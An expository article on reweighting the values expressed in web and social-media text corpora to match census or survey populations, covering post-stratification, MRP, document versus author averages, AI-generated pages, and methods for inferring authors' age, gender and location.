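# Reweighting the values expressed in text corpora to match human populations

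## Why a text corpus does not speak for a population

A text corpus is a collection of texts gathered for study or for training a computer model. The largest consist mostly of web pages and social media posts, and a fair number of those texts take a position on a question of value, such as whether a country should admit more migrants or how far children should obey their parents. But the people who wrote these texts are not a cross-section of any country, let alone of the world, so a tally of their positions does not measure what people in general think.

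Reweighting is one proposed remedy. An analyst estimates who wrote each text and where, then compares that mix of writers with a census or a large survey. The analyst gives more weight to texts from under-represented groups and less to texts from over-represented ones, until the weighted mix matches the population on the chosen traits. Pollsters have corrected their samples this way for decades. Text is harder to reweight, mainly because a web page usually doesn't record its writer's age or home town, which pollsters can ask respondents for.

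### Who writes the text

A person's writing appears in a web corpus only if they have an internet connection, write publicly, and produce text that corpus builders keep. Each step favours some people over others.

Internet access is the easiest step to measure. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 76% of the world's population uses the internet in 2026, which leaves 2 billion people offline. According to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026), the agency estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones. The other gaps are smaller: 82% of urban residents are online compared with 63% of rural ones, 86% of people aged 15 to 24 compared with 74% of everyone else, and 79% of men compared with 74% of women. So a corpus with one text from every internet user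 would have nearly the right balance of men and women but still badly under-represent the poorest countries.

Real corpora are even less representative than that, because most users write little. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that a quarter of US Twitter users posted 97% of the tweets in the summer of 2021, as The Star's *Study* (2021) reported. The pattern is almost identical on TikTok, though its users post videos. Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024) cites Pew's finding that the quarter of adult US users who posted most produced 98% of public videos. About a third of US adults used TikTok at the time and only about half of those posted, so roughly one US adult in six posted anything.

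Corpus builders then choose among the texts that exist. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews the sources that language model developers had come to treat as good text: Wikipedia, books, news, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and a small number of them wrote most of it. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% were liberal, compared with 19% who were conservative. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on a corpus of pages linked from Reddit. In an open copy of that corpus, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents.

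Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used to pick web pages for GPT-3. The filter is a classifier that scores a page by how much it resembles Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages rather than a random web page. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. They tested only one filter, from 2020, and the demographic figures describe each school and its surroundings, not the students who wrote the articles. But any filter that learns quality from a reference set seems likely to favour people whose writing resembles that set.

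### Why anyone wants the population's answer

Part of the motive for reweighting comes from social science. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) note in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* that surveys representing a whole country are expensive and infrequent. Social media posts are cheap and arrive continuously, so they might fill the gaps between surveys if analysts could correct for who posts.

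The other motive is that language models learn from such corpora and then answer questions for very large numbers of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares 21 models with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. People differed a good deal in the values they preferred in a model's answers, even within one country. But all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational values (less deference to religion and traditional authority) and self-expression values (tolerance and participation ahead of economic and physical security).

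That lean could reflect the values of people in general or of those who write online, and developers may also have introduced it when they tuned the models after the main round of training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the mostly English datasets behind three openly documented model families and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the large datasets for the main round of training, and by more than four to one in the smaller datasets for later tuning. In validation tests, the classification missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, which on its own would understate the imbalance. Across eight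 policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88.

This is decent evidence that models resemble their training text, though a correlation cannot show where a model's stance came from. It is not evidence about whether the text resembles the public, because Ceron and colleagues did not compare their documents with any population. A two-to-one ratio of left to right would be unremarkable if the population split the same way. To separate the views of people in general from those of people who write online, an analyst needs to know what the corpus would express if its authors matched the population.

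Researchers usually measure a population's beliefs and values with the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981. Its teams have since worked in over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to *World Values Survey (WVS)*, a project summary from the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research. An eighth wave began in January 2024. The seventh, which ran from 2017 to 2022, targeted everyone aged 18 or over who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. National teams drew probability samples, in which people are selected by chance rather than volunteering, and mostly interviewed them face to face. The standard was an effective sample of 1,200 per country, with 1,000 for the smallest countries and at least 1,500 for large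 and diverse ones.

AI researchers like the WVS for its breadth. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites its coverage of 66 countries and regions, its long run of comparable questions, and the similarity of those questions to the prompts researchers give models. But national teams did not have to translate the questionnaire into languages spoken by less than 15% of a country's population, so the survey probably serves linguistic minorities less well.

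Most researchers who compare values across countries use surveys rather than text. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) explains that other sources lack broad country coverage, a shared way of measuring values, and demographic information about each person. A reweighting project has to fill these same gaps, by inference where the data are missing. It also needs a survey anchor, meaning a survey result that supplies the population shares or is used to calibrate or check the estimate from text.

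### Weighting a sample to match a population

The target population is the group of people an estimate should describe, such as the adults of Kenya. A cell is a group within that population that shares a combination of traits, such as women aged 30 to 39. Post-stratification weights each cell of a sample so that its share of the weighted sample equals its share of the target population.

A hypothetical corpus contains 100 texts, each by a different author. Eighty authors are young and 20 are old, while the target population is half young and half old. Each text either supports or opposes some statement.

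| Cell | Share of corpus | Share of population | Support for the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Old | 20% | 50% | 30% |

In the raw corpus, 56 of 80 young authors (70%) and 6 of 20 old authors (30%) support the statement, so overall support is 62%. The population is half young and half old, so matching it means counting each young author as 0.625 authors and each old author as 2.5. This reweighting alone lowers support to 50%, the average of the two groups' rates.

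The two figures differ by 12 points, which is the product of two gaps. Young people's share of the authors is 30 points higher than their share of the population, and support is 40 points higher among young authors than among old authors (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). If either gap were zero, weighting would change nothing. A corpus with a very lopsided set of authors can therefore still give the right figure on a question where the groups agree.

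Suppose a language model trained on this corpus endorses the statement in about 62% of its answers. That rate matches the people who wrote the text and is 12 percentage points higher than the population's. Someone who saw only the 62% figure could not tell whether it reflected the writers' views or the population's.

Real applications use more traits. In *Benchmarking sample-based estimates to population values* (2026), the corpus linguist Lukas Sönning works through a hypothetical case with 200 speakers, some of whom use a new linguistic form. A fifth of the speakers are women and two fifths are young. Older women and older men each make up 25% of the population, but they are 10% and 50% of the sample, so each older woman counts as 2.5 people and each older man as half a person. Weighting raises the rate of the new form from 10% to 15%, because women use it more and the sample has too few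 of them. The same arithmetic applies to opinions.

A pollster who knows people's traits in advance can divide the population into groups and draw the right number from each, which is called stratification. Often the pollster learns those traits only in the interview and has to correct the sample afterward, which is post-stratification. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, describes it as "the analysis of unstratified sample data as if they were stratified" in a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on his blog. The post cites a 1979 paper by Holt and Smith that is a standard reference for the method. In their simulated surveys, the post-stratified average was usually much closer to the truth than the plain average, though the plain average was sometimes closer. They also saw an advantage in correcting afterward, since an analyst can choose different groups for different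 questions once the data are in.

The number of cells grows quickly, however. Two sexes, four age bands and 50 US states make 400 cells, so a national poll of 1,000 people averages two or three respondents in each. Political scientists who wanted opinion by state used to pool surveys over many years, often ten or more, to get enough respondents. In *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004) built on work by Gelman and Little from 1997. They fitted a statistical model to all the respondents at once, so that the estimate for a cell with few respondents could draw on data from the others, and then averaged the cell estimates, weighted by population share. This technique is now called multilevel regression and post-stratification, or MRP. Park and colleagues tested it on polls from before the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections, and its estimates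 were closer to the actual state results than those of the models then common in political science.

MRP was first used on polls that aimed to represent the country. Analysts have since applied it to samples that do not, which *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Amaliah, 2022) lists among its frequent uses. Social media data is an extreme case, because nobody designed the sample. Wang and colleagues applied the approach to Twitter, whose British users were more often young and male than the country as a whole. Twitter did not supply its users' ages or genders, so they trained a neural network to infer both from names, biographies and profile pictures in 32 languages. They then compared the inferred counts with official population figures to estimate how likely each group was to be on the platform. The correction gave more accurate estimates of how many people live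 in European regions. This supports the demographic half of the method but does not test whether it can estimate a population's opinions.

### What the method needs

Every text or account needs a label for the cell its writer belongs to. For web pages, the analyst nearly always has to infer this label. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of the widely used web corpus C4, warns that information about authors is often unavailable in such text.

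The analyst also needs population shares for the same cells, so even a trait that sharply divides opinion can't be used for weighting if nobody has counted how many people have it. Wang and colleagues used only age and gender, partly because census figures for education and income are not widely available.

Reweighting also requires a measure of the expressed value, which is the position a text takes as coded by a person or a classifier. Human coders do not always agree on that position. When two annotators marked 200 documents for Ceron and colleagues, their agreement ranged from 0.48 on restrictive financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

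Even with all of these, the estimate depends on the assumption, which statisticians call ignorability, that people in a cell who write hold the same values as people in that cell who do not. The 50% in the example is correct only if the 20 old authors support the statement at the same rate as all old people, including those who have never posted anything, and the young authors support it at the same rate as all young people.

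## What exactly is being estimated

In the example above, every author wrote one text. Real authors write very different amounts, so "the values a corpus expresses" could refer to several numbers, some of them far apart. An analyst can average over documents, over authors, or over authors weighted to match the population. None of these averages necessarily equals the result of a survey.

### Four averages

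The document average ignores who wrote what. Let $v_i$ be the position of document $i$, coded as 1 if it supports a statement and 0 if it opposes it. Over the $M$ documents that take a position, the average is

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i$$

Language models learn from tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long document gives a model more to learn from than a short one. A token average therefore weights each document by its length in tokens, $t_i$, which gives $\sum t_i v_i / \sum t_i$.

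The author average counts each writer once. If there are $K$ authors, and the documents by author $a$ have an average position of $\bar v_a$, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a=1}^{K} \bar v_a$$

The representative-author average is the target of reweighting. It is what the corpus would express if its authors matched the target population. Each author gets a weight $w_a$, which is their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the authors:

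$$R = \frac{\sum_a w_a \bar v_a}{\sum_a w_a}$$

The survey average covers all $N$ people in the population, including those who never write anything. If $s_j$ is the answer person $j$ would give to an interviewer, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

The earlier example had 80 young authors, 56 of whom supported the statement, and 20 old authors, 6 of whom did. Now suppose the young supporters write three texts each and everyone else writes one, for a total of 212 texts, 174 of them supportive. Suppose also that opposing texts are twice as long as supportive ones, and that a survey would find that 60% of young people and 30% of old people support the statement.

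| Average | Support for the statement |
|---|---|
| Documents | 82% |
| Tokens | 70% |
| Authors | 62% |
| Representative authors | 50% |
| Survey | 45% |

The document average is 37 points higher than the survey average. Of those points, 20 arise because young supporters write more than anyone else, and 12 because the corpus has too many young authors. The other 5 arise because young authors support the statement more often than young people in general. Weighting authors by demographics removes only the 12 points. Counting each author once removes the 20 points, but the analyst has to know which texts share an author.

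The right average depends on the question. An analyst predicting what a language model will learn from a corpus needs the document or token average, since ordinary training doesn't adjust for who wrote what. An analyst studying public opinion needs the survey average. Reweighting estimates the representative-author average, which equals the survey average only if ignorability holds and people write what they would tell an interviewer.

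### Whether each person counts equally

The formula for $R$ gives every author in a cell the same say, however much they write. An analyst could instead let each author count in proportion to their output. Both versions fit one formula:

$$R_\lambda = \frac{\sum_a w_a \lambda_a \bar v_a}{\sum_a w_a \lambda_a}$$

Setting $\lambda_a = 1$ counts people equally, while setting $\lambda_a = n_a$, the number of documents by author $a$, counts them by output. In the example, support is 50% if people count equally and 71% if they count by output. A new corpus collected from equal numbers of young and old people who wrote as much as these authors do would show 71% support. Equal counting suits a comparison with a survey, which records one answer per person, and counting by output suits an estimate of what a more representative training corpus would contain.

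Weighting the documents so that each age group accounts for half of the total gives an estimate of 59%. This balances the two groups, but the most prolific writers still dominate within each group.

Medical statisticians face the same choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups of patients, such as those at one hospital, to a treatment. They can average over patients or over hospitals. *Saturation in G* (2026) writes both as one weighted average, in which each cluster's weight is either its size or 1. In a corpus, each author corresponds to a hospital and each document to a patient.

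The choice of what to estimate can change a study's conclusion. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed a published trial under several definitions of the treatment effect, which differed in how they weighted patients and summarised the clusters. The estimated odds ratio ranged from 1.38 (not statistically significant) to 1.83 (statistically significant).

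For a corpus, the two averages differ only if people who write more also tend to express different values. The exact relation is

$$D - A = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_a, \bar v_a)}{\bar n}$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of documents per author and the covariance is taken across authors. If output has nothing to do with values, the covariance is zero and an analyst can safely average over documents.

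This could matter a lot on Twitter, where a quarter of US users posted 97% of the tweets. Suppose support for some policy is 10 points higher among these heavy users than among everyone else, and how much people tweet is unrelated to their views within each group. The document average is then 7.2 points higher than the author average, because heavy users make up 25% of the author average but 97% of the document average.

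### Texts that are hard to assign to a person

Suppose one person writes 10,000 posts and 10,000 other people write one post each. The prolific author gets half the weight in the document average but only 1/10,001 of the weight in the author average. Reweighting can raise that share again. If this person is the only author in a cell that makes up 2% of the population, they get 2% of the weight in the representative-author average, whether they wrote one post or 10,000. The extra posts give a more precise measure of that person's views but no information about anyone else in the cell.

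This is why it matters whether an analyst starts from posts or accounts. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) warn in *TED-On*, a framework for errors in research on online behaviour, that posts are not independent signals from an equal number of people. Sometimes nobody can link posts to a lasting account, so only the document average is available.

Company pages don't fit into any cell, because a company has no age or sex. An employee wrote the page, but a hotel's statement on climate change is weak evidence of what its copywriter thinks. Such pages should count in the document average, since a model will train on them, but not in the other averages. Sen and colleagues note that analysts may mistake accounts run by organisations or automated programs for people, so an author-based estimate needs some way to detect these accounts.

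Many web pages probably have no obvious individual author. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sorted web domains by how well other sites link to them. The least-linked 99% of domains hold about 70% of the pages with enough text to analyse. These domains consist of personal sites, local organisations and small businesses such as a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Only the personal sites have an obvious individual author.

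A text can quote positions that its writer does not hold. For example, a journalist can quote a senator's case for the death penalty without endorsing it. In the document average, the quoted words count like any others. For an average over authors, the coder should record only what the journalist argues, which may be nothing. An analyst could also treat the senator as the author of the quoted passage, but this would give more weight to people whom journalists often quote.

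If a character in a novel defends revenge killing, the text contains the argument, but the novelist may reject it. For averages of authors' values, the safest rule is to record no position for fiction unless the author states one outside the story.

How duplicated pages should count depends on who made the copies. If 500 news sites carry the same agency article, the document average counts it 500 times, while an author average should count it as one article by one writer. But when 500 people repost an argument because they agree with it, each repost is some evidence about the person who reposted it. Corpus builders often delete duplicates without distinguishing these cases. Ceron and colleagues, for example, sampled a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large training corpus. Its document average can differ from the original's even though the same people wrote both.

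### Pages that nobody wrote

A page generated entirely by AI has no human author to weight. Somebody may have prompted the model and published the result, but that person may not hold the views on the page or even have read it.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

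Their sample comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web. They used 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 and aimed to draw 20,000 domains from each. To include enough well-connected sites, they divided the domains into six groups by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a domain and how important those sites are. They took every domain in the top group, sampled domains from the other five, and then picked pages at random within each domain. This produced 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of text.

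They ran one AI detector on every page and a second on those with English text, then corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Almost no web text came from AI before 2022, so they treated flags on pages from that period as false alarms. To estimate how often the detectors missed AI text, they used collections of texts of known origin. Finally, they used post-stratification, weighting the results by language, length, PageRank group and domain type to match the full set of eligible pages, just as surveys weight responses to match a population of people.

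The share of AI-written text is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same main detector and estimated the share at 32.8% for pages entirely in English. Pew did not correct for AI text the detector missed, but this explains only part of the gap. In one benchmark the detector caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts, and at that rate Pew's 10% would correspond to a true share of at most about 14%.

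Visokay and colleagues also seem to have set the detector to flag pages more readily than Pew did. It flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in Pew's early samples. Both teams found a steep rise in flagged pages, so the rise is easier to trust than either team's estimate of the level. Pew also found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages it could date to after ChatGPT's release, so corpora that favour recent text will contain more AI-written text.

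The measured share of AI text also depends on the unit of weighting. AI text appears on 30.2% of pages with 300 or more words but only 15.2% of those with fewer than 150, so pages with AI text probably make up more than 24% of all tokens. Weighting by likely readership would lower the share. In the August 2026 snapshot, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked group and 27.5% in the least-linked. Across all snapshots, the best-linked group contains only 4.2% of pages but makes up 30.2% of what a person following links at random would see.

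The 24% includes human writing that a model edited, so it is not the share of pages without a human author. If the argument in an edited page is the writer's own, the page still has a human author, and there is no reason to discard it. The estimate also leaves out most social media, which Common Crawl often can't reach, and individual short posts, which detectors can't judge reliably. An analyst therefore can't use it to determine how much of a collection of tweets came from a model.

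If a fraction $q$ of the documents have no human author, the document average splits into two parts:

$$D = (1-q)H + qG$$

where $H$ is the average position of the human-written documents and $G$ that of the generated ones. Suppose 24% of documents are generated, and that 70% of those support a statement compared with 50% of the human-written ones. The document average is then 54.8%. No set of demographic weights corrects the extra 4.8 points, because the generated pages belong to no cell. An analyst has to remove them before weighting. Otherwise the software that infers authors' traits will assign these pages an age and sex anyway, and the estimate will count a language model's output as the views of, say, middle-aged men.

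### How a text becomes a number

All of these averages take the position $v_i$ as given, but a person or a model first has to read the document and determine it. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, did this for five corpora of the kind used to train language models. They started from a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Between 1,500 and 2,158 respondents said whether they agreed with each ruling.

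For each case, the researchers searched the corpora for keywords and the names of the parties. For a case about methods of execution, the keywords included "lethal injection" and "capital punishment". They collected 57 to 2,005 documents per case from Dolma, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. They skipped documents longer than about 4,000 words, which were too long for the scoring model.

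That model, Llama 3 70B, rated how far each document supported the court's ruling, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked it as unrelated. The researchers averaged the scores for each case and converted each average to a probability, which they used as the corpus's position on that case.

To check the scores, they labelled a random sample of 80 documents by hand (the paper's appendix says 60). The Spearman correlation between the human and model scores, which measures how similarly they rank the documents, was 0.68. Two people both labelled 20 of the documents, and the correlation between their scores was 0.76, so the model agreed with a person nearly as well as a second person did.

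But a Spearman correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are right on average. If a model rated every document half a point too high, the correlation would be the same, but the corpus would look more supportive than it is. This error hardly matters for finding the cases on which a corpus is most supportive, but it is a serious problem for estimating how many people hold a view.

Ceron and colleagues' tests show that coding errors can vary with both political leaning and the type of text. On US news articles, their method for classifying political leaning detected 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Leaving aside false alarms, a collection with two left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one would appear to have a ratio of 1.57 to one. On documents from a training corpus, the method detected 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning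 ones, so the same true ratio would appear as 1.82 to one. A correction based on news articles would therefore be too large for web pages. This supports the argument in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) that researchers should validate a model on their own task, whatever its scores on standard benchmarks.

Reweighting can also magnify coding errors. In the running example, old people are 20% of authors and 50% of the population. If the coder understates old authors' support by 10 points but codes young authors correctly, the author average is 2 points too low and the representative-author average is 5 points too low. An analyst should therefore check the coding separately in the cells that receive the largest weights.

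Only about 5.4% of the documents in the large training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left or right. Any average of expressed values describes only the small part of a corpus that takes a side, whereas a survey interviewer asks everyone in the sample.

Xu and colleagues used their scores to test whether models resemble their training text or the public. They put the 32 survey questions to eight models, 30 times each, with six versions of the prompt. Answers from two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma's positions at 0.57 and 0.63. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with the surveyed opinions of the public as a whole, Democrats, or Republicans. Answers from GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo correlated significantly more strongly with three of the corpora than with any of these groups.

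There were exceptions. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public stand-in for its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, which was not a significant difference. The multilingual model BLOOMZ did not correlate significantly with any corpus. OLMo provides the best evidence because its two versions were the only models in the study known to have trained on the exact corpus the researchers examined.

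The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that a model's positions resemble the average position of the documents in its training text. It can't show what the people who wrote that text think, because it weights documents, not writers. An advocacy group with 200 pages on abortion counts 200 times as much as a person with one blog post. The model also judged whether the document supported the ruling, which is a different question from whether its writer did. For example, one of the paper's sample documents, about gun control, largely reports what Barack Obama said and how gun owners reacted.

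The study also cannot show why the text and the public differ. The corpora may over-represent certain groups, or a few prolific writers may dominate them. People may also write different things from what they tell interviewers. Weighting the authors to match the US population might bring the corpus closer to the survey or move it further away. To find out, a researcher would need to know who wrote each document, or at least which cell the author belonged to.

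## Inferring who wrote a text, and where

The best evidence about authors is what they say about themselves, followed by their names and photos, and then by how they write. A language model can consider all of this evidence at once, but it can infer very little about an author from one short post compared with a full profile. Inferring an author's country requires separate methods, partly because a text about Kenya can be written anywhere.

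### What authors say about themselves

Many websites have an "about" page that introduces whoever runs them. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered these pages from 24 Common Crawl snapshots between 2020 and 2023. They kept English sites that had a page with a term such as "about-me", "about-us" or "bio" in its URL. They then paired each about page with a random page from the same site, which gave them a self-description and a sample of other text for 10.3 million websites.

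Organisations ran about 7.7 million of these sites and individuals 2.6 million, so an analyst who wants an average over people loses three quarters of the sample. Some sites could be classified by their address, since "about-us" suggests an organisation and "about-me" a person. A classifier sorted the rest using features such as how often the page used "I" or "we" and how many people it named.

Lucy and colleagues then looked for roles that individuals claim for themselves, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". A simple word search would also pick up the roles of other people mentioned on about pages, such as customers, so the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to pick out only the self-descriptions. It found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' about pages. Authors claimed a role in arts, design, entertainment, sports or media on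 1.1 million sites and one in education on 308,000, proportions that don't look like those of any workforce.

A stated role is strong evidence, but it is seldom the trait an analyst needs, because censuses count people by age and sex and most roles indicate neither. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because authors state them less often and guessing them risks error. A few roles do indicate age or sex, such as "retired teacher" or "mother", but women who mention being mothers on their websites may not be typical of mothers.

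Some social media users state their age or gender in their bios. Wang and colleagues searched Twitter for set phrases such as "26 y/o dude" and for tweets that wished another user a happy birthday. A careful search of this kind makes few mistakes, but most users never write anything it could find.

### Names and photos

A model can learn from the profiles of users who state a trait how to infer it for users who don't. Wang and colleagues built the neural network for their Twitter study this way and called it M3, for multimodal, multilingual and multi-attribute.

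M3 takes a user's username, screen name, bio and profile picture. One part of the network processes the picture. Three others process the texts one character at a time, along with a code for the language, since the same letters can mean different things in different languages. A final part combines the results and gives probabilities for gender, for four age bands (18 or under, 19 to 29, 30 to 39, and 40 or over) and for whether the account belongs to an organisation.

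The first training labels came largely from users who stated a trait. Wang and colleagues blanked out the words that revealed the trait so that the network had to learn from other clues in the profile. But most of these profiles were in English, and they wanted M3 to work in 32 languages. Faces vary less between languages than words do, so they trained the picture part first and ran it on 37 million unlabelled profiles. When its confidence was at least 90% for a user's gender, or 70% for their age, they used the prediction as a training label for the parts that process text. They also translated labelled bios word by word with bilingual dictionaries.

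M3 does not use tweets, because many users appear only once in a sample of tweets, which leaves too little text to work with. Another reason to leave tweets out is that if an analyst infers age from the same words that express an opinion, errors in age will tend to depend on the opinion.

Wang and colleagues scored M3 by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the groups, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision (the share of users placed in a group who belong there) with recall (the share of a group's members that the model finds), and a perfect score is 1. On 4,732 profiles in 32 languages, M3 scored 0.915 for gender and 0.425 for age. Always choosing the most common group would have scored 0.334 and 0.187. In 2019, a model could usually tell men from women on Twitter but was poor at telling people in their twenties from people in their thirties.

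These scores only measure how well M3 matched the labels of crowd workers, who judged each user's age and gender from the same names, bios and pictures, without asking the user. The workers mostly agreed with each other about gender (a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but less about age (0.57), so some of M3's apparent mistakes about age may be the workers' errors.

M3 can learn most of what it infers about gender from either pictures or text alone, scoring 0.837 with pictures and 0.862 with text. It was also better than earlier tools at identifying organisations, catching 81% of them compared with 64% for the next best system, and it mistook only about 1% of people for organisations. On a set of photos balanced by skin tone, M3 correctly identified the gender of 99.3% of lighter-skinned people but only 93.4% of darker-skinned people. Two commercial systems had gaps of about 12 points between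 the two groups.

### Writing style

A blog post or news comment may come without a profile, in which case the analyst has only the words. The simplest tool is a lexicon that gives each word a weight. To estimate an author's age, the analyst multiplies each word's weight by its share of the text and adds up the results:

$$\text{age} = \beta_0 + \sum_w \beta_w \frac{n_w}{n}$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears, $n$ is the length of the text in words, and $\beta_0$ is the intercept. The weights come from a regression on texts by people of known age, and are negative for words that young people use more and positive for words that older people use more. For gender, the sign of a sum of the same form determines which of the two labels the text gets.

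Suppose the starting value is 30, "homework" has a weight of −500 and "grandson" a weight of 900. In a 400-word post, four uses of "homework" make up 1% of the words, which lowers the age estimate by 5 years. Four uses of "grandson" raise it by 9 years. If a grandfather writes such a post about helping his grandson with homework, his estimated age is therefore 34.

A real lexicon has many more words, so no single word matters this much, but it has the same weakness. It measures a text's topic and formality, which depend on the occasion as well as the writer. A lexicon built from Facebook posts may therefore do badly on legal blogs. Lexicons also do badly on short texts, which contain few of the heavily weighted words.

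### A language model's guess from one text

An analyst can infer an author's traits without a lexicon by listing the possible labels and asking a language model to choose among them. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 members of a YouGov survey panel. The panel members had reported nine traits themselves, so the labels used to score the models are more trustworthy than the ones Wang and colleagues used to score M3.

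GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused to label between 76% and 99% of posts, depending on the trait, while Claude labelled at least 75% of posts for every trait. Claude's answers on race were right 79% of the time, but 79% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have been just as accurate. It correctly labelled 96% of White authors, 17% of Black authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and at most 3% of authors in each remaining group.

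The same baseline, always naming the largest group, is a fair test for the other traits. Claude beat it by 69% to 54% on gender and by 35% to 31% on ideology. On the remaining six traits, which include age, education and income, it did no better or did worse.

The posts averaged only 92 characters, and a single short post is weak evidence of who wrote it, even when groups write about different things. In this panel, 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 or over were about news and social issues, compared with 15.3% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 34.7% of all posts. People aged 65 or over made up 18% of the panel, so if everyone posted equally often, learning that a post is about these topics would raise the chance that its author is 65 or over from 18% to only 25% (0.18 × 0.487 / 0.347). All three models were at least a year old when the study appeared, and newer ones may do somewhat better,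 but no model can infer a trait from text that contains no evidence of it.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested more recent models on longer texts, but used only three. The texts were handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness by three students: a male aged 17, a female aged 28 and a male aged 45. Six models had to match the answers to the students' ages and genders. Random matching would match a third of the answers correctly on average.

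| Model | Answers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% |

The 17-year-old wrote formally and hedged a lot, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. The three weakest models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Even the stronger models relied partly on eliminating the other options. When Lee asked for an age without offering options, Claude Fable 5 came within three years of the teenager's age in 26% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 33%, while the three weakest models never did.

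Lee acknowledges that three texts on one topic in one language cannot show how often models make this mistake. Lee also chose the texts because they go against stereotype, and running more than a thousand sessions on them added no new writers. Still, for five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong, which is a warning to anyone who plans to keep only a model's most confident guesses.

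### A language model's guess from a whole profile

Models infer a person's demographics much better when they have more information about that person. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 increasing amounts of information about 263 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They switched to GPT-4o for the last step, which added the profile picture.

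| Information | Age (six bands) | Gender | Race or ethnicity | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the largest group) | 24% | 56% | 34% | 6% |
| Names | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| Names and bio | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| The same and one post | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| The same and two more posts | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| The same and profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

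A user's name is nearly enough to infer gender. It also helps with age, since an American called Deborah is likely to be older than one called Jayden, but the bio and first post add more. The next two posts add almost nothing on age. Even with all the information, the model got all three traits right for only about half of the users, and a mistake on any trait puts an author in the wrong cell. Yang and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with M3 on the same inputs. GPT-5 was right more often about age (66% compared with 51%, using three age bands) and slightly more often about gender (98% compared with 94%).

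These users were easy cases, because Yang and colleagues looked for people who had posted about their own birthdays, then dropped anyone whose age, gender or race was unclear. Their annotators judged race mainly from selfies, so the last row partly measures whether a model and a person interpret a photo the same way.

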